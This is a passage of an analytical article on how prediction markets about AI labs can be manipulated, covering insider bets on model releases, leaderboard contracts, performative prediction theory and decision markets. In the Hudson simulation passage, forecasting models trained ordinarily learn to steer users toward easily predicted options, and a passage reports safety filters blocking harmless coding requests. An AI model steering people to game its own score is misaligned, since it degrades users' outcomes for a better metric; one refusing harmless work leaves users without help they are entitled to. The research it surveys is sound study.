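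Pre-release testing also gives a lab's staff valuable inside information. In June 2026 traders bet on the score Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would have when it entered the Arena table. The contracts for scores of at least 1520, 1530, 1540 and 1550 each drew between about $75,000 and $189,000. By the end, traders were certain that the score was at least 1530 but below 1540. An employee who had seen a private test score would have had a large advantage.

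A first score is also easier to move than an established one. Arena said in 2025 that it had been listing pre-release models after 2,000 votes. With that few votes, luck can put a score about 15 points too high or too low, which is more than the gap between the contracts' score thresholds. A few dozen extra wins could add 10 points, and an observer would have trouble telling them from luck. Outsiders would struggle to direct votes to a model with no public name yet, but the lab's staff would know which one it was.

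A lab can also influence the result by timing a release. A company with a stronger model ready could launch it before the noon check or wait until the next day. The June 20 contract limits this a little, because a model that was not on Polymarket's list when the contract opened counts as "Other". A lab could not make a listed model win by launching a new one, but it could still displace the favourite from first place. In the contract on the best model at the end of 2026, the winner is a company, so a late launch can improve a lab's own chances as well as reduce a rival's.

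### Who pays Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. It launched the paid service for labs and other companies in September 2025, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). Its annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026. By June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), annualised revenue had reached $100 million and every major lab was using the leaderboard.

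In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Salesforce Ventures, Dell Technologies Capital and earlier investors including Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also took part.

There is no evidence that a lab can buy a better rank. Arena would lose customers if people stopped trusting the table, and it has more money than a university project to spend on catching fake votes. But bettors depend on decisions Arena makes for its own reasons, such as which models to show most often and when to retire them. Castle points out that a website whose figures settle bets pays to investigate fake activity, while the exchange collects the trading fees.

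### A coding test without voters

When a bet depends on a test rather than a public vote, outsiders can't vote for a favourite, but a lab can still change the result by releasing a model. Kalshi, for example, has a contract on which company's model will have the highest "Coding Average" on the LiveBench website at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. LiveBench tests how well models write and complete code, and its operators regularly rewrite the questions so that a model can't simply memorise the answers.

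In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the race for best AI coding model with 85.99 points, two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Kalshi traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of winning. A panel of eight experts was less confident, with median forecasts of 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. Seven of the eight thought the factor most likely to change the race was whether OpenAI would release a Codex version of GPT-5.6. If they were right, a few people at OpenAI had more influence over the contract than all its traders.

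A lab can also affect its score without releasing a new model. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June because of US export controls, and brought it back on July 1 with new safety filters. The filters sometimes blocked harmless coding requests, and some experts thought the 85.99 already reflected this. A small adjustment to such a filter might change a coding score enough to matter in a close race. The staff who made it could give good safety or business reasons, whatever bets they held.

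Smaller companies can change the outcome too. Abacus.AI had reached fifth place, with 82.47 points, by further training a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that had scored 81.45. Kalshi had no contract on Abacus.AI. If a company without a contract finishes first, all nine listed contracts pay nothing, and the panel put the chance of that at 9.5%. Someone who had bet against the favourite could profit whichever company beat it.

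Under the rules, corrections made to the table after the deadline also don't count. This gives traders a quick and definite result, but a mistake or a disqualified entry would still count, as the fake streams did in the "Earrings" contract.

### Listings and remarks

Bets on company events are among the safer ones from manipulation, at least when the events involve large sums. In a market on Anthropic's valuation when it first sells shares to the public, the most popular range was $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Executives and bankers can influence the valuation, but moving it by even 1% would mean moving it by more than $15 billion, and they would win only part of a market with $319,365 in volume. They would be tempted only if the valuation were already very close to the edge of a range.

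A contract on whether a company will go public by a certain date is easier to influence, because a short delay can reverse the result. Struct shows $742,000 in trading on whether OpenAI would go public by the end of 2026. A banker or lawyer who could delay the paperwork by a week might be more tempted to do so than OpenAI itself.

Bets on what an executive will say are among the easiest to move, since one sentence decided the Coinbase contracts. A contract on whether a lab's chief executive will say "superintelligence" at a product launch would be just as easy to move, and people would expect to hear the word anyway.

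### Release dates

OpenAI fired an employee over bets on prediction markets but did not name the person or describe the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a February 2026 Wired report. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the dismissal in an internal message.

Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, that flagged 77 Polymarket positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The bets concerned the release dates of products including GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser came out, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

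One of the flagged bets was that Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive. Someone placed it from a new wallet two days after the board removed him in November 2023. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to trade again.

The browser bets are hard to explain as luck, but the total of 77 is less informative. Unusual Whales looked at account age, trading history and bet size, so its list was bound to include many new accounts with large bets. A fairer test would also count the new accounts that bet heavily on an OpenAI launch and lost. Polymarket's records also don't show who owns a wallet. The four winning accounts that The Information found are just as hard to judge, because they placed their bets within about a week before the GPT-5.2 launch, when rumours are common.

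These cases all concern what traders knew. There is no public evidence that anyone has brought forward or delayed an AI release to win a bet.

The largest later case also concerns knowledge rather than a release. Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo allegedly traded contracts on who would be the most searched people on Google in 2025. The contracts settled on a list that Google published that December, and prosecutors say he had seen the data behind it in an internal tool, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). On September 2, 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). In theory, an employee with enough access to a list like this could change it as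 well as read it.

Searches for suspicious trades are also better at catching people who trade on leaks than people who delay a launch to win a bet. Somebody who learns a launch date buys Yes shortly beforehand, often at a low price, and makes a conspicuous profit when the product appears. A trader who plans to delay the launch buys No instead. If a release by the deadline already looks doubtful, No has a high price, so the profit per contract is small and the trader looks like one of many sceptics. An investigator would have to compare the trades with the lab's records of who asked for more time, which are not public.

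## Can publishing a forecast be enough to make it come true?

A published forecast can cause the event it predicts if the people who decide the outcome read it and act on it. Researchers have worked out the theory in some detail. They also have fairly good evidence that outsiders can change a forecast, but much less evidence that events then follow the changed forecast.

### A prediction that changes its own target

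*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it predicts the applicant is likely to default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes default more likely. The paper models this effect by letting the probability of each outcome depend on the prediction, whereas standard theories of machine learning assume that predictions don't affect outcomes.

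Suppose a widely read analyst publishes her probability p that an AI lab will release a new model this quarter. Customers plan around her forecast, and the lab doesn't like to disappoint them. If she publishes 0%, the chance of a release is 20%. If she publishes 100%, it is 80%. In general the true chance is

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

Only a forecast of 50% is correct once she has published it, so 50% is the fixed point. Now suppose a client pays her under the quadratic rule, which starts at a dollar and subtracts the squared error. The amount she expects to lose from that dollar is

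(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80 cents |
| 25% | 35% | 76 cents |
| 50% | 50% | 75 cents |
| 75% | 65% | 76 cents |
| 100% | 80% | 80 cents |

The only correct forecast, 50%, pays the analyst the least. She loses (p − q)² for inaccuracy and q(1 − q) because the event is hard to predict. At 50% she is perfectly accurate, but she loses 25 cents because the release is as likely to happen as not. At 100% she loses 4 cents for inaccuracy and 16 cents for unpredictability, a total of only 20 cents.

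An analyst who wants the best score will therefore publish 0% or 100%, though she won't believe either number. Both pay 80 cents on average, so even a small bet on the release would determine which one she publishes.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good prediction, which can be defined using L(p, r), the expected loss from forecast p when people have reacted to forecast r. A forecast p* is performatively stable if choosing p = p* minimises L(p, p*), meaning that no other forecast would have had a lower expected loss given how people reacted to p*. A forecast p is performatively optimal if it minimises L(p, p), the expected loss when people react to p itself. In the analyst's case, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal.

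A forecaster who only learns from past results ends up at the stable forecast. If the analyst keeps publishing 80%, she finds that releases happen 68% of the time. When she changes her forecast to 68%, the true chance drops to about 61%, and she keeps revising until she reaches 50%. Companies do something similar when they retrain a model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the world. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are also close together, but otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available choice, as it does for the analyst.

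When the forecast has less influence, the optimal forecast can be a milder exaggeration. Suppose the true chance is 0.45 + 0.3p. The stable forecast is then about 64%, and the optimal one is 75%. If the analyst publishes 75%, the true chance becomes 67.5%, so her optimal forecast overstates it by 7.5 percentage points.

### Several correct forecasts, or none

Some events have more than one fixed point, meaning a forecast that would be correct once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, after which its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match its readers' behaviour, any forecast below 60% moves towards 10% and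 any above 60% moves towards 90%. Someone who had bet against the bank's shares would want the newspaper to publish 90%, and nobody could later fault that forecast for being inaccurate.

Herbert Simon found a similar problem with election polls in the 1950s. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, he showed that a pollster can always find a forecast that will come true after voters react to it, without changing the winner. But other forecasts may also come true if published, and those would elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

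A correct forecast must exist if the true probability changes continuously with the forecast. If people react abruptly to the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government orders social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large Covid wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave is certain. Every forecast above 50% is then too high, and every other forecast is too low.

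### Who has the power to move events?

A forecaster's influence depends partly on whether people can get forecasts elsewhere. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour or other data that it could cause by changing its predictions:

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

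Here z(u) describes person u now, z_f(u) describes the same person after the company takes action f, and dist measures the difference. For a video site, z could be the hours a viewer spends each week on one kind of video, and f could be a new recommendation algorithm. If the algorithm with the largest effect would change this time by an average of one hour per viewer, the site's performative power is one hour.

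A company with little performative power can do no better than fit its predictions to its data, while one with a lot can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In the model that Hardt and colleagues use, adapting to a company's predictions takes people effort or money. A monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each person differently. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and when two companies offer perfect substitutes, neither may have any.

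The analyst was influential because everybody read her and she had no rivals. If her readers had several equally trusted forecasts to compare, she might be able to change the chance of a release by only 5 percentage points instead of 60. If the fixed point were still at 50%, honest reporting would then give her the best score.

A prediction market usually divides this influence among many traders. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles close to a fixed point. The result doesn't cover a trader rich enough to move the price alone. It also doesn't determine which fixed point the market will reach in a case like the bank run.

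### Why proper scoring rules don't solve the problem

A different proper scoring rule would not necessarily make the analyst honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, the only fixed point is not the best report in some situations. This can happen even when each percentage point added to the forecast moves the true chance by less than a point. If people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never the best report.

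The reason is that a small exaggeration costs very little. The analyst whose forecast p makes the true chance 0.45 + 0.3p would be accurate at the fixed point of 64%. If she reports one point more, the true chance rises by 0.3 points, so her forecast is 0.7 points too high. The quadratic rule squares this error, so it costs her only about 0.005 cents. The higher chance also makes the release slightly easier to predict, which earns her about 0.09 cents.

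Oesterheld and colleagues also calculate how far the best report can be from the truth. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, the limit is

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − ½|

where L is the most that the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. For the analyst who publishes 75%, this gives 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, exactly the amount by which she exaggerates. If L is below 1, the report can also be no further from the fixed point than L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|, which in her case is about 11 points.

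They then simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions. Across 948 cases, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two completely certain but conflicting forecasts are 1.41 apart. In these toy models, the forecaster knows exactly how people will react. A real forecaster would have to guess, so she might exaggerate too little or too much.

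For yes-or-no questions, a client can make the error as small as she likes by choosing an unusual scoring rule. But the reward for accuracy then has to vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider unrealistic. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

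### Two proposed repairs

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Suppose the analyst's forecast can affect the release only by influencing whether a rival lab launches first. She could publish a 30% chance of release if the rival launches first and a 70% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast might change the rival's decision, but it wouldn't change the chance of release in either case, so both numbers could be correct.

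This works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. If the lab's engineers also read the forecast and relax, both numbers could be wrong.

Ordinary scoring can still reward a dishonest conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who warns drivers away from a road that is hard to predict. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 50% on Route A and 75% on Route B, and drivers take the road with the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, drivers take Route A and she expects to earn 75 cents under the quadratic rule. If she claims that Route A has an 80% chance of a jam, they take Route B and she expects to earn 81 cents, because jams there are easier to predict. The lie goes undiscovered because no one drives on Route A. Markets that people use to choose between options have the same weakness.

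Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to change the payment. One applies when the forecast guides a single decision-maker. The client can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a smaller amount for accuracy. To do this, the client must put a value on every outcome and know the smallest difference in expected value between any two options.

The client could instead estimate how unpredictable the event was and stop charging the forecaster for that unpredictability. The first analyst would then lose only (p − q)², which is zero at her fixed point of 50% and 4 cents at either extreme, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. But the client needs at least two results under the same conditions to make the estimate, and a lab launches a particular model only once.

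In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) makes conditional forecasters compete by paying each one her own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering drivers to a road that is easier to predict, since this raises every forecaster's score equally.

Suppose two forecasters cover the roads, and drivers believe the more favourable forecast for each road. One forecaster claims an 80% chance of a jam on Route A, while the other honestly reports 50%. Drivers believe the 50% forecast and still take Route A, and the liar expects to lose 9 cents to her competitor. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing her report, the drivers choose the better road. He also proves that a scoring rule that treats all forecasters and outcomes alike can achieve this only if it is zero-sum.

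The proofs assume that the forecasters all know the same true probabilities and care only about their scores. A forecaster who owned a café on Route B could still send drivers there by predicting a clear road, if the extra customers were worth more than she would lose to the competing forecaster.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the user towards options that were easy to predict, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete did not learn to steer, and competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with real-world data.

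### How easily can a trader move a price?

A trader who wants to make an event happen through a market price first has to move the price and keep it there long enough for people to notice. Those people then have to respond in a way that brings the event about. Researchers have tested the first step much more thoroughly than the second.

Older studies, such as Rhode and Strumpf's, mostly found that false prices soon disappear. In an experiment published in 1998, Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seems to have disappeared within about 20 minutes.

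Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi found much longer-lasting effects in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users bet with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. Many of the markets were about AI. In some markets, chosen at random, they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In others they bought No until it fell by 5 points, and they left the rest alone. They spent no more than the equivalent of $2 on any market.

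These trades opened a gap of about 10 points between the average Yes market and the average No market. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. In a follow-up on 110 markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. Other traders again reversed only part of the push over the six days with complete data.

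The older results may differ because they came from a different kind of market. Racetrack bettors probably agree roughly on each horse's chances, so they notice when the odds look wrong. On Manifold, the average market had only 27 traders at the time of the push, and a 5-point change probably still left the price looking plausible. Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, and 17% in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus, another well-known forecasting site, had the same question, but that difference could be due to chance.

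A small market is cheap to move, but few people may see its price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 173.7 million Polymarket trades with news articles from 2024 and 2025. In the days after a price moved at least 5 points amid heavy one-sided trading, articles related to the market were about 33% more likely than usual to quote its odds. The price move may not have caused the increase, since the same news could have interested both traders and journalists. Whether articles quoted the odds depended much more on how prominent the market already was than on the size of the move.

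They also estimated how much trading it takes to move a market by 5 points and have a news article quote it. Suppose the move takes $20,000 of trading and journalists quote 2% of such markets within a week. A trader would need about 50 attempts, or $1 million of trading, for each mention. Their estimates were similar for obscure and prominent markets, at about $0.7 million to $1 million, because markets that cost less to move were also less likely to appear in the news. The trader wouldn't necessarily lose the whole amount, since the contracts would still be worth something.

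News organisations have made these prices easier to find. Polymarket has a deal with Dow Jones that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, and rival exchanges have similar partnerships with CNN, CNBC and Fox.

### Do people act on a false price?

In the laboratory, a manipulated price can lead people into bad decisions. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) had traders bet on whether a hidden event was "Black" or "White". Each trader received a clue that was right two thirds of the time. Observers watched the market and divided 100 units of money between the two answers. In one session, the researchers added well-funded manipulators who knew the answer and earned money only when the observers invested in the wrong colour. The manipulators misled the observers, although the traders' unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained useful information.

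Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favour the manipulators. In an earlier experiment by Oprea and colleagues, manipulators who also bore their own trading losses did not make observers less accurate. Neither experiment tested whether a forecast can fulfil itself, because the observers' decisions could not change the outcome being forecast.

People may also react by ignoring the price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. Distrust makes it harder to influence decisions through a false price, but managers also lose the benefit of accurate prices.

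Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of a price from the effect of the news behind it. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that political markets can coordinate donors, journalists and party officials because each knows the others can see the same number. In the day after Joe Biden's June 2024 debate, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw from the presidential race rose from about 19% to roughly 50%. He later withdrew, but his donors had seen the debate as well as the odds, so his withdrawal doesn't show that the odds influenced them.

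Nechepurenko expects a price to have more influence if it lasts, if many kinds of traders support it and if other platforms agree. He combines several measures of trading into an index of how credible a price move is. The index gives a higher score to one-sided trading, which he takes as a sign of consensus, but he acknowledges that it could also come from someone manipulating a thin market. He considers it an open question how much prices affect events, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reaches the same view about elections.

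*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the blog post that quotes Simon, also collects cases in which forecasts may have changed events. Some are speculative, and the post labels them that way.

| Forecast | What happened next | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| A dubious 2017 poll put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow | The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 to 63 cents, then partly recovered; Kid Rock said he would take a "hard look" at running | Good for the price, because of the timing; speculative for his plans |
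| Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a high chance of winning the 2016 US election | FBI director James Comey told Congress days before the vote that he had reopened an investigation into her emails | Comey later said that expecting her to win was a factor; the effect on the result is uncertain |
| The same forecasts | Some of her supporters may have stayed at home | Speculative |
| A 2014 forecast warned of 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 | Other countries stepped in, and there were far fewer cases | Later accounts describe the forecast as a "call to arms"; its share of the credit is unknown |
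| A coordinated group sent in about a third of the survey answers in one round of a contest on whether scientific studies would replicate | Some forecasts would have changed | Good for the forecasts; no sign of any effect on the studies |

The Ebola and Comey cases have the best evidence that a forecast affected people's decisions, and in both the forecast probably made its own outcome less likely. The Ebola forecast also assumed that nobody would take further action, so it could have been accurate about what would happen in that case even though the 1.4 million cases never happened.

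A trader who hopes to profit this way therefore has to know which way people will react and how strongly. Suppose he holds 200,000 Yes contracts on a model's release and raises the price by 5 points for long enough for people to react. If the true chance of release rises by 0.6 points for every point the price rises, as it did for the first analyst, his contracts become worth $6,000 more on average. If it rises by only 0.05 points, the gain is $500. If the higher price makes a release less likely, he loses money.

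By Ibrahim and Zaki's estimates, he would have to trade at least $700,000 to expect a single mention in the news. An investor with a large stake in the lab might consider that worthwhile. The engineer who could cut short a round of testing raised the chance of a release by 50 percentage points, whether or not anybody read a forecast.

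## What goes wrong when decisions are made by the forecast?

A price has far more influence over events when somebody has promised in advance to act on it. In a decision market, a manager opens a prediction market on how well each of her options would turn out, then picks the option with the best forecast. Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a project manager who must hire one of two software developers. One market forecasts whether the project will finish on time if she hires the first developer, and another forecasts the same for the second. She will see only one of those results, so the market on the developer she turns down is void, and everyone who traded in it gets their money back.

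Hanson later proposed running a government this way and called it "futarchy". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law if the markets forecast higher welfare with it than without it. Traders would thus decide how to pursue the goals voters had chosen. Whoever writes the markets' questions would also have a lot of power. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which discusses futarchy for online organisations that normally decide by members' votes, notes that a handful of people might determine the details and the values built into them, even if the members approve the plan.

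### How a false price can pay

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a trader can profit by steering the manager to a worse option, even if she doesn't care which one the manager picks. Suppose option A has an 80% chance of success and is priced at 80 cents. Option B has a 60% chance but is priced at 30 cents because other traders underrate it. The manager will adopt whichever option has the higher price. Just before the market closes, a trader arrives who knows both true chances. The market pays her for improving the price's score, as Alice and Bob's market maker did, but here the score follows the quadratic rule.

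If the trader is honest, she leaves A alone and raises B to 60 cents. The manager picks A, which voids the market for B. The trader earns nothing because B's price was the only one she corrected.

Now suppose she raises B to 60 cents and also pushes A down to 50. The manager picks B. The trader receives 33 cents if B succeeds and loses 27 cents if it fails, so her expected gain is

0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.09

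The false price for A costs her nothing, because it leads the manager to reject A, which voids the market in which she lied. The manager ends up with a 60% chance of success instead of 80%, and will probably never find out, because B's price was accurate and nobody will see how A would have done.

This trader gets paid for her biggest correction by using the same weakness that the forecaster who scared drivers away from Route A used to bring about an event that was easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem when a manager relies on one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best. According to Hudson, their proof covers every rule that treats all outcomes alike.

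### Sometimes choosing the worse option on purpose

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* describes a fix. The manager gives every option some chance of being adopted, picks one at random according to those chances, and divides each trader's payment by the chance she gave the option she picked. With two options, for example, she might adopt the one with the higher price 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time.

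If the trader is honest, B has only a 5% chance, but her payment for correcting it is 20 times as large. She expects

0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.09

If she pushes A down to 50 cents, B has a 95% chance of being chosen, and she expects to gain 0.95 × (0.09 / 0.95) from correcting B, which is still 9 cents. That gain no longer depends on which option the manager favours. But her false price for A now has a 5% chance of counting. If it counts, her average loss of 9 cents is multiplied by 20, so the lie costs her 9 cents on average.

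| What the trader does | Expected gain if the manager always picks the higher price | Expected gain with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves A at 80 cents, raises B to 60 | Nothing | 9 cents |
| Pushes A down to 50 cents, raises B to 60 | 9 cents | Nothing |

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is likely to pick, they neglect the others. He can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and making the less likely ones count for more when he picks them.

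Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give traders a full incentive to report honestly only if every option, even a bad one, has some chance of being adopted. If the manager would never adopt B, a trader's payment can't depend on how B would have turned out, so she has no reason to report honestly about it.

The repair requires the manager to deliberately adopt the worse option 5% of the time, which lowers her average chance of success from 80% to 79%. That might be acceptable when choosing between two decent suppliers, but a hospital could hardly give one patient in twenty a dangerous treatment to keep its forecasters honest. The repair also makes the payments much more extreme. The honest trader has a 3% chance of receiving $6.60, a 2% chance of losing $5.40 and a 95% chance of getting nothing. She has to be able to cover a $5.40 loss for an expected gain of 9 cents, which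 would put off anyone who dislikes risk.

Lowering B's chance to 1% would mean fewer bad choices but multiply payments by 100. The manager can wait until trading ends and then set the chances to fit her budget, as long as traders trust her to give every option some chance. If she can pay this trader at most $3.30, B needs at least a 10% chance, because a correct forecast of B's success earns 33 cents before the adjustment, and a 10% chance multiplies that by 10.

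*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a scheme with contracts that people buy and sell. A harder problem is that the manager has to keep her promise. Once she has seen that A is better, she has a strong reason to skip the draw and adopt A. In the hiring example, Chen and colleagues concede that taking the slower developer on purpose is "simply not credible behavior".

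A manager who wants to take the best option every time could instead ask one expert for a recommendation and pay him a share of the profit. This gives him the same goal as her, but she loses the knowledge of everyone else in the market. Hudson's competing forecasters also let her take the best option every time. But if there are three or more, she can't safely average their forecasts, because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several who understate the best option.

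### Do traders exploit the weakness?

The lie is safe only for a trader who is sure to trade last. If another informed trader sees A at 50 cents, he can push the price back to 80. The manager then picks A, and the second trader expects to earn 9 cents while the first expects to lose 9.

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested this with people recruited online. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 black, and participants knew how many were black in each. They traded in one market per urn, and a simulated manager who wanted a black ball used the prices to decide which urn to draw from. Participants manipulated prices when they traded alone, could move prices far enough, and knew that the manager would always or almost always follow the prices. When the researchers added a second trader, the manipulation disappeared. Random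 choices by the manager didn't measurably reduce manipulation, and they led to more wrong decisions.

This is good evidence that the problem is smaller in a busy market than the theory implies. It is weaker evidence about markets where large sums are at stake, because participants earned only about $2.50 for a quarter of an hour's work, and few people would look hard for a clever lie for so little. The second trader also knew exactly what was in both urns, so he could recognise a false price at once. In a market on a research project, the other traders may not know enough to tell a lie from an informed opinion.

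### Traders who care what the manager decides

The trader in Othman and Sandholm's problem cares only about her winnings. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, study a trader who also gains from the decision. In their example, a health agency orders flu vaccine according to a market's forecast of the coming season. A vaccine maker may know a lot about flu, but it sells more vaccine if the forecast is high.

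The market can still work if everyone knows about this interest. Suppose the company's data point to either a 30% or a 60% chance of a severe season, and convincing the agency of the higher figure is worth $20,000 to the company. The market pays $100,000 per point under the quadratic rule. A company whose data point to 30% would lose only $9,000 on average by raising the price to 60 cents, so other traders have no reason to believe a price of 60 cents. Raising the price to 75 cents would lose it $20,250 on average, more than the $20,000 it would gain by misleading the agency.

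A company with strong data would lose only $2,250 by pushing the price to 75 cents, so it can prove that its data are strong by exaggerating them. The other traders understand this and bring the price back to 60 cents. The agency gets an accurate forecast, and the company has in effect paid $2,250 for its credibility. Chen and colleagues prove that such outcomes can exist in a model with two traders and the logarithmic rule. In other outcomes of the same model, the company trades the same way whatever its data show, and the agency learns less.

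A large enough interest in the decision can make this kind of proof impossible. In the vaccine example, a company with weak data can expect to lose at most $49,000, even if it pushes the price to a full dollar. If deceiving the agency were worth $60,000 to the company, no trade would be expensive enough to show that it was honest.

Secrecy about outside interests makes the problem worse. A neutral trader with strong data would move the price to 60 cents, and a company with weak data could copy her. Chen and colleagues show that when traders are unsure whether someone has a large outside interest, the market can't reliably reveal everything traders know.

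### When managers stop believing the price

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which suspicion alone led managers to choose worse policies. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan put eight traders and four managers in each session. One of three states was true. Each trader knew one state that was false, and the traders' clues together revealed the true one. The traders bought and sold contracts on the three states, and the managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 units if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose either of the others, and gained 100 if it kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders would each receive 1,000 units if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy.

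In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round included these manipulators. In the other half, the managers knew only that there was a 50% chance it did. The table covers the rounds without manipulators.

| | Managers knew there were no manipulators | Managers thought there might be |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the true state had the highest price | 93% | 95% |
| Votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% |
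| Average payoff from always following it | 343 | 374 |
| Average payoff implied by the actual votes | 312 | 237 |

The prices were equally good guides in both groups, but the suspicious managers gave up more than a third of what they could have earned. Many of them voted for the status quo.

The managers' suspicion was reasonable, because they couldn't tell which rounds had manipulators, and when manipulators were present but not announced, the true state had the highest price in only 68% of rounds. But they overreacted. Across all the rounds in which they were unsure whether manipulators were present, they would have averaged 242 units by always following the highest price, compared with 100 for ignoring the market. In the rounds with manipulators, their votes implied an average payoff below 100, partly because they often voted for a policy that ranked lower by price.

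### A foundation chooses between two AI programmes

Suppose a foundation has $10 million for one of two AI research programmes. It will fund whichever has the higher price in a market on whether each programme will satisfy an independent panel in three years. Programme A has an 80% chance and a price of 80 cents, while programme B has a 60% chance and a price of 30 cents. The market pays $100,000 per point, and applicants may trade. Winning the grant is worth $1 million to B's team in salaries and reputation.

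If the foundation funds the programme with the higher price, B's team can push A down to 50 cents at no cost, raise B to 60 and win the grant. The team also expects to make $9,000 from the market by correcting B's price. It probably knows more about programme B than anyone else, so the foundation can't easily separate the team's useful information from its sales pitch.

The foundation could adopt the repair, with a 5% chance for the programme with the lower price. B's team would then do best to move both prices to about 70 cents, with B just ahead. Compared with honest trading, this costs it

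$100,000 × (0.10² + 0.10²) = $2,000

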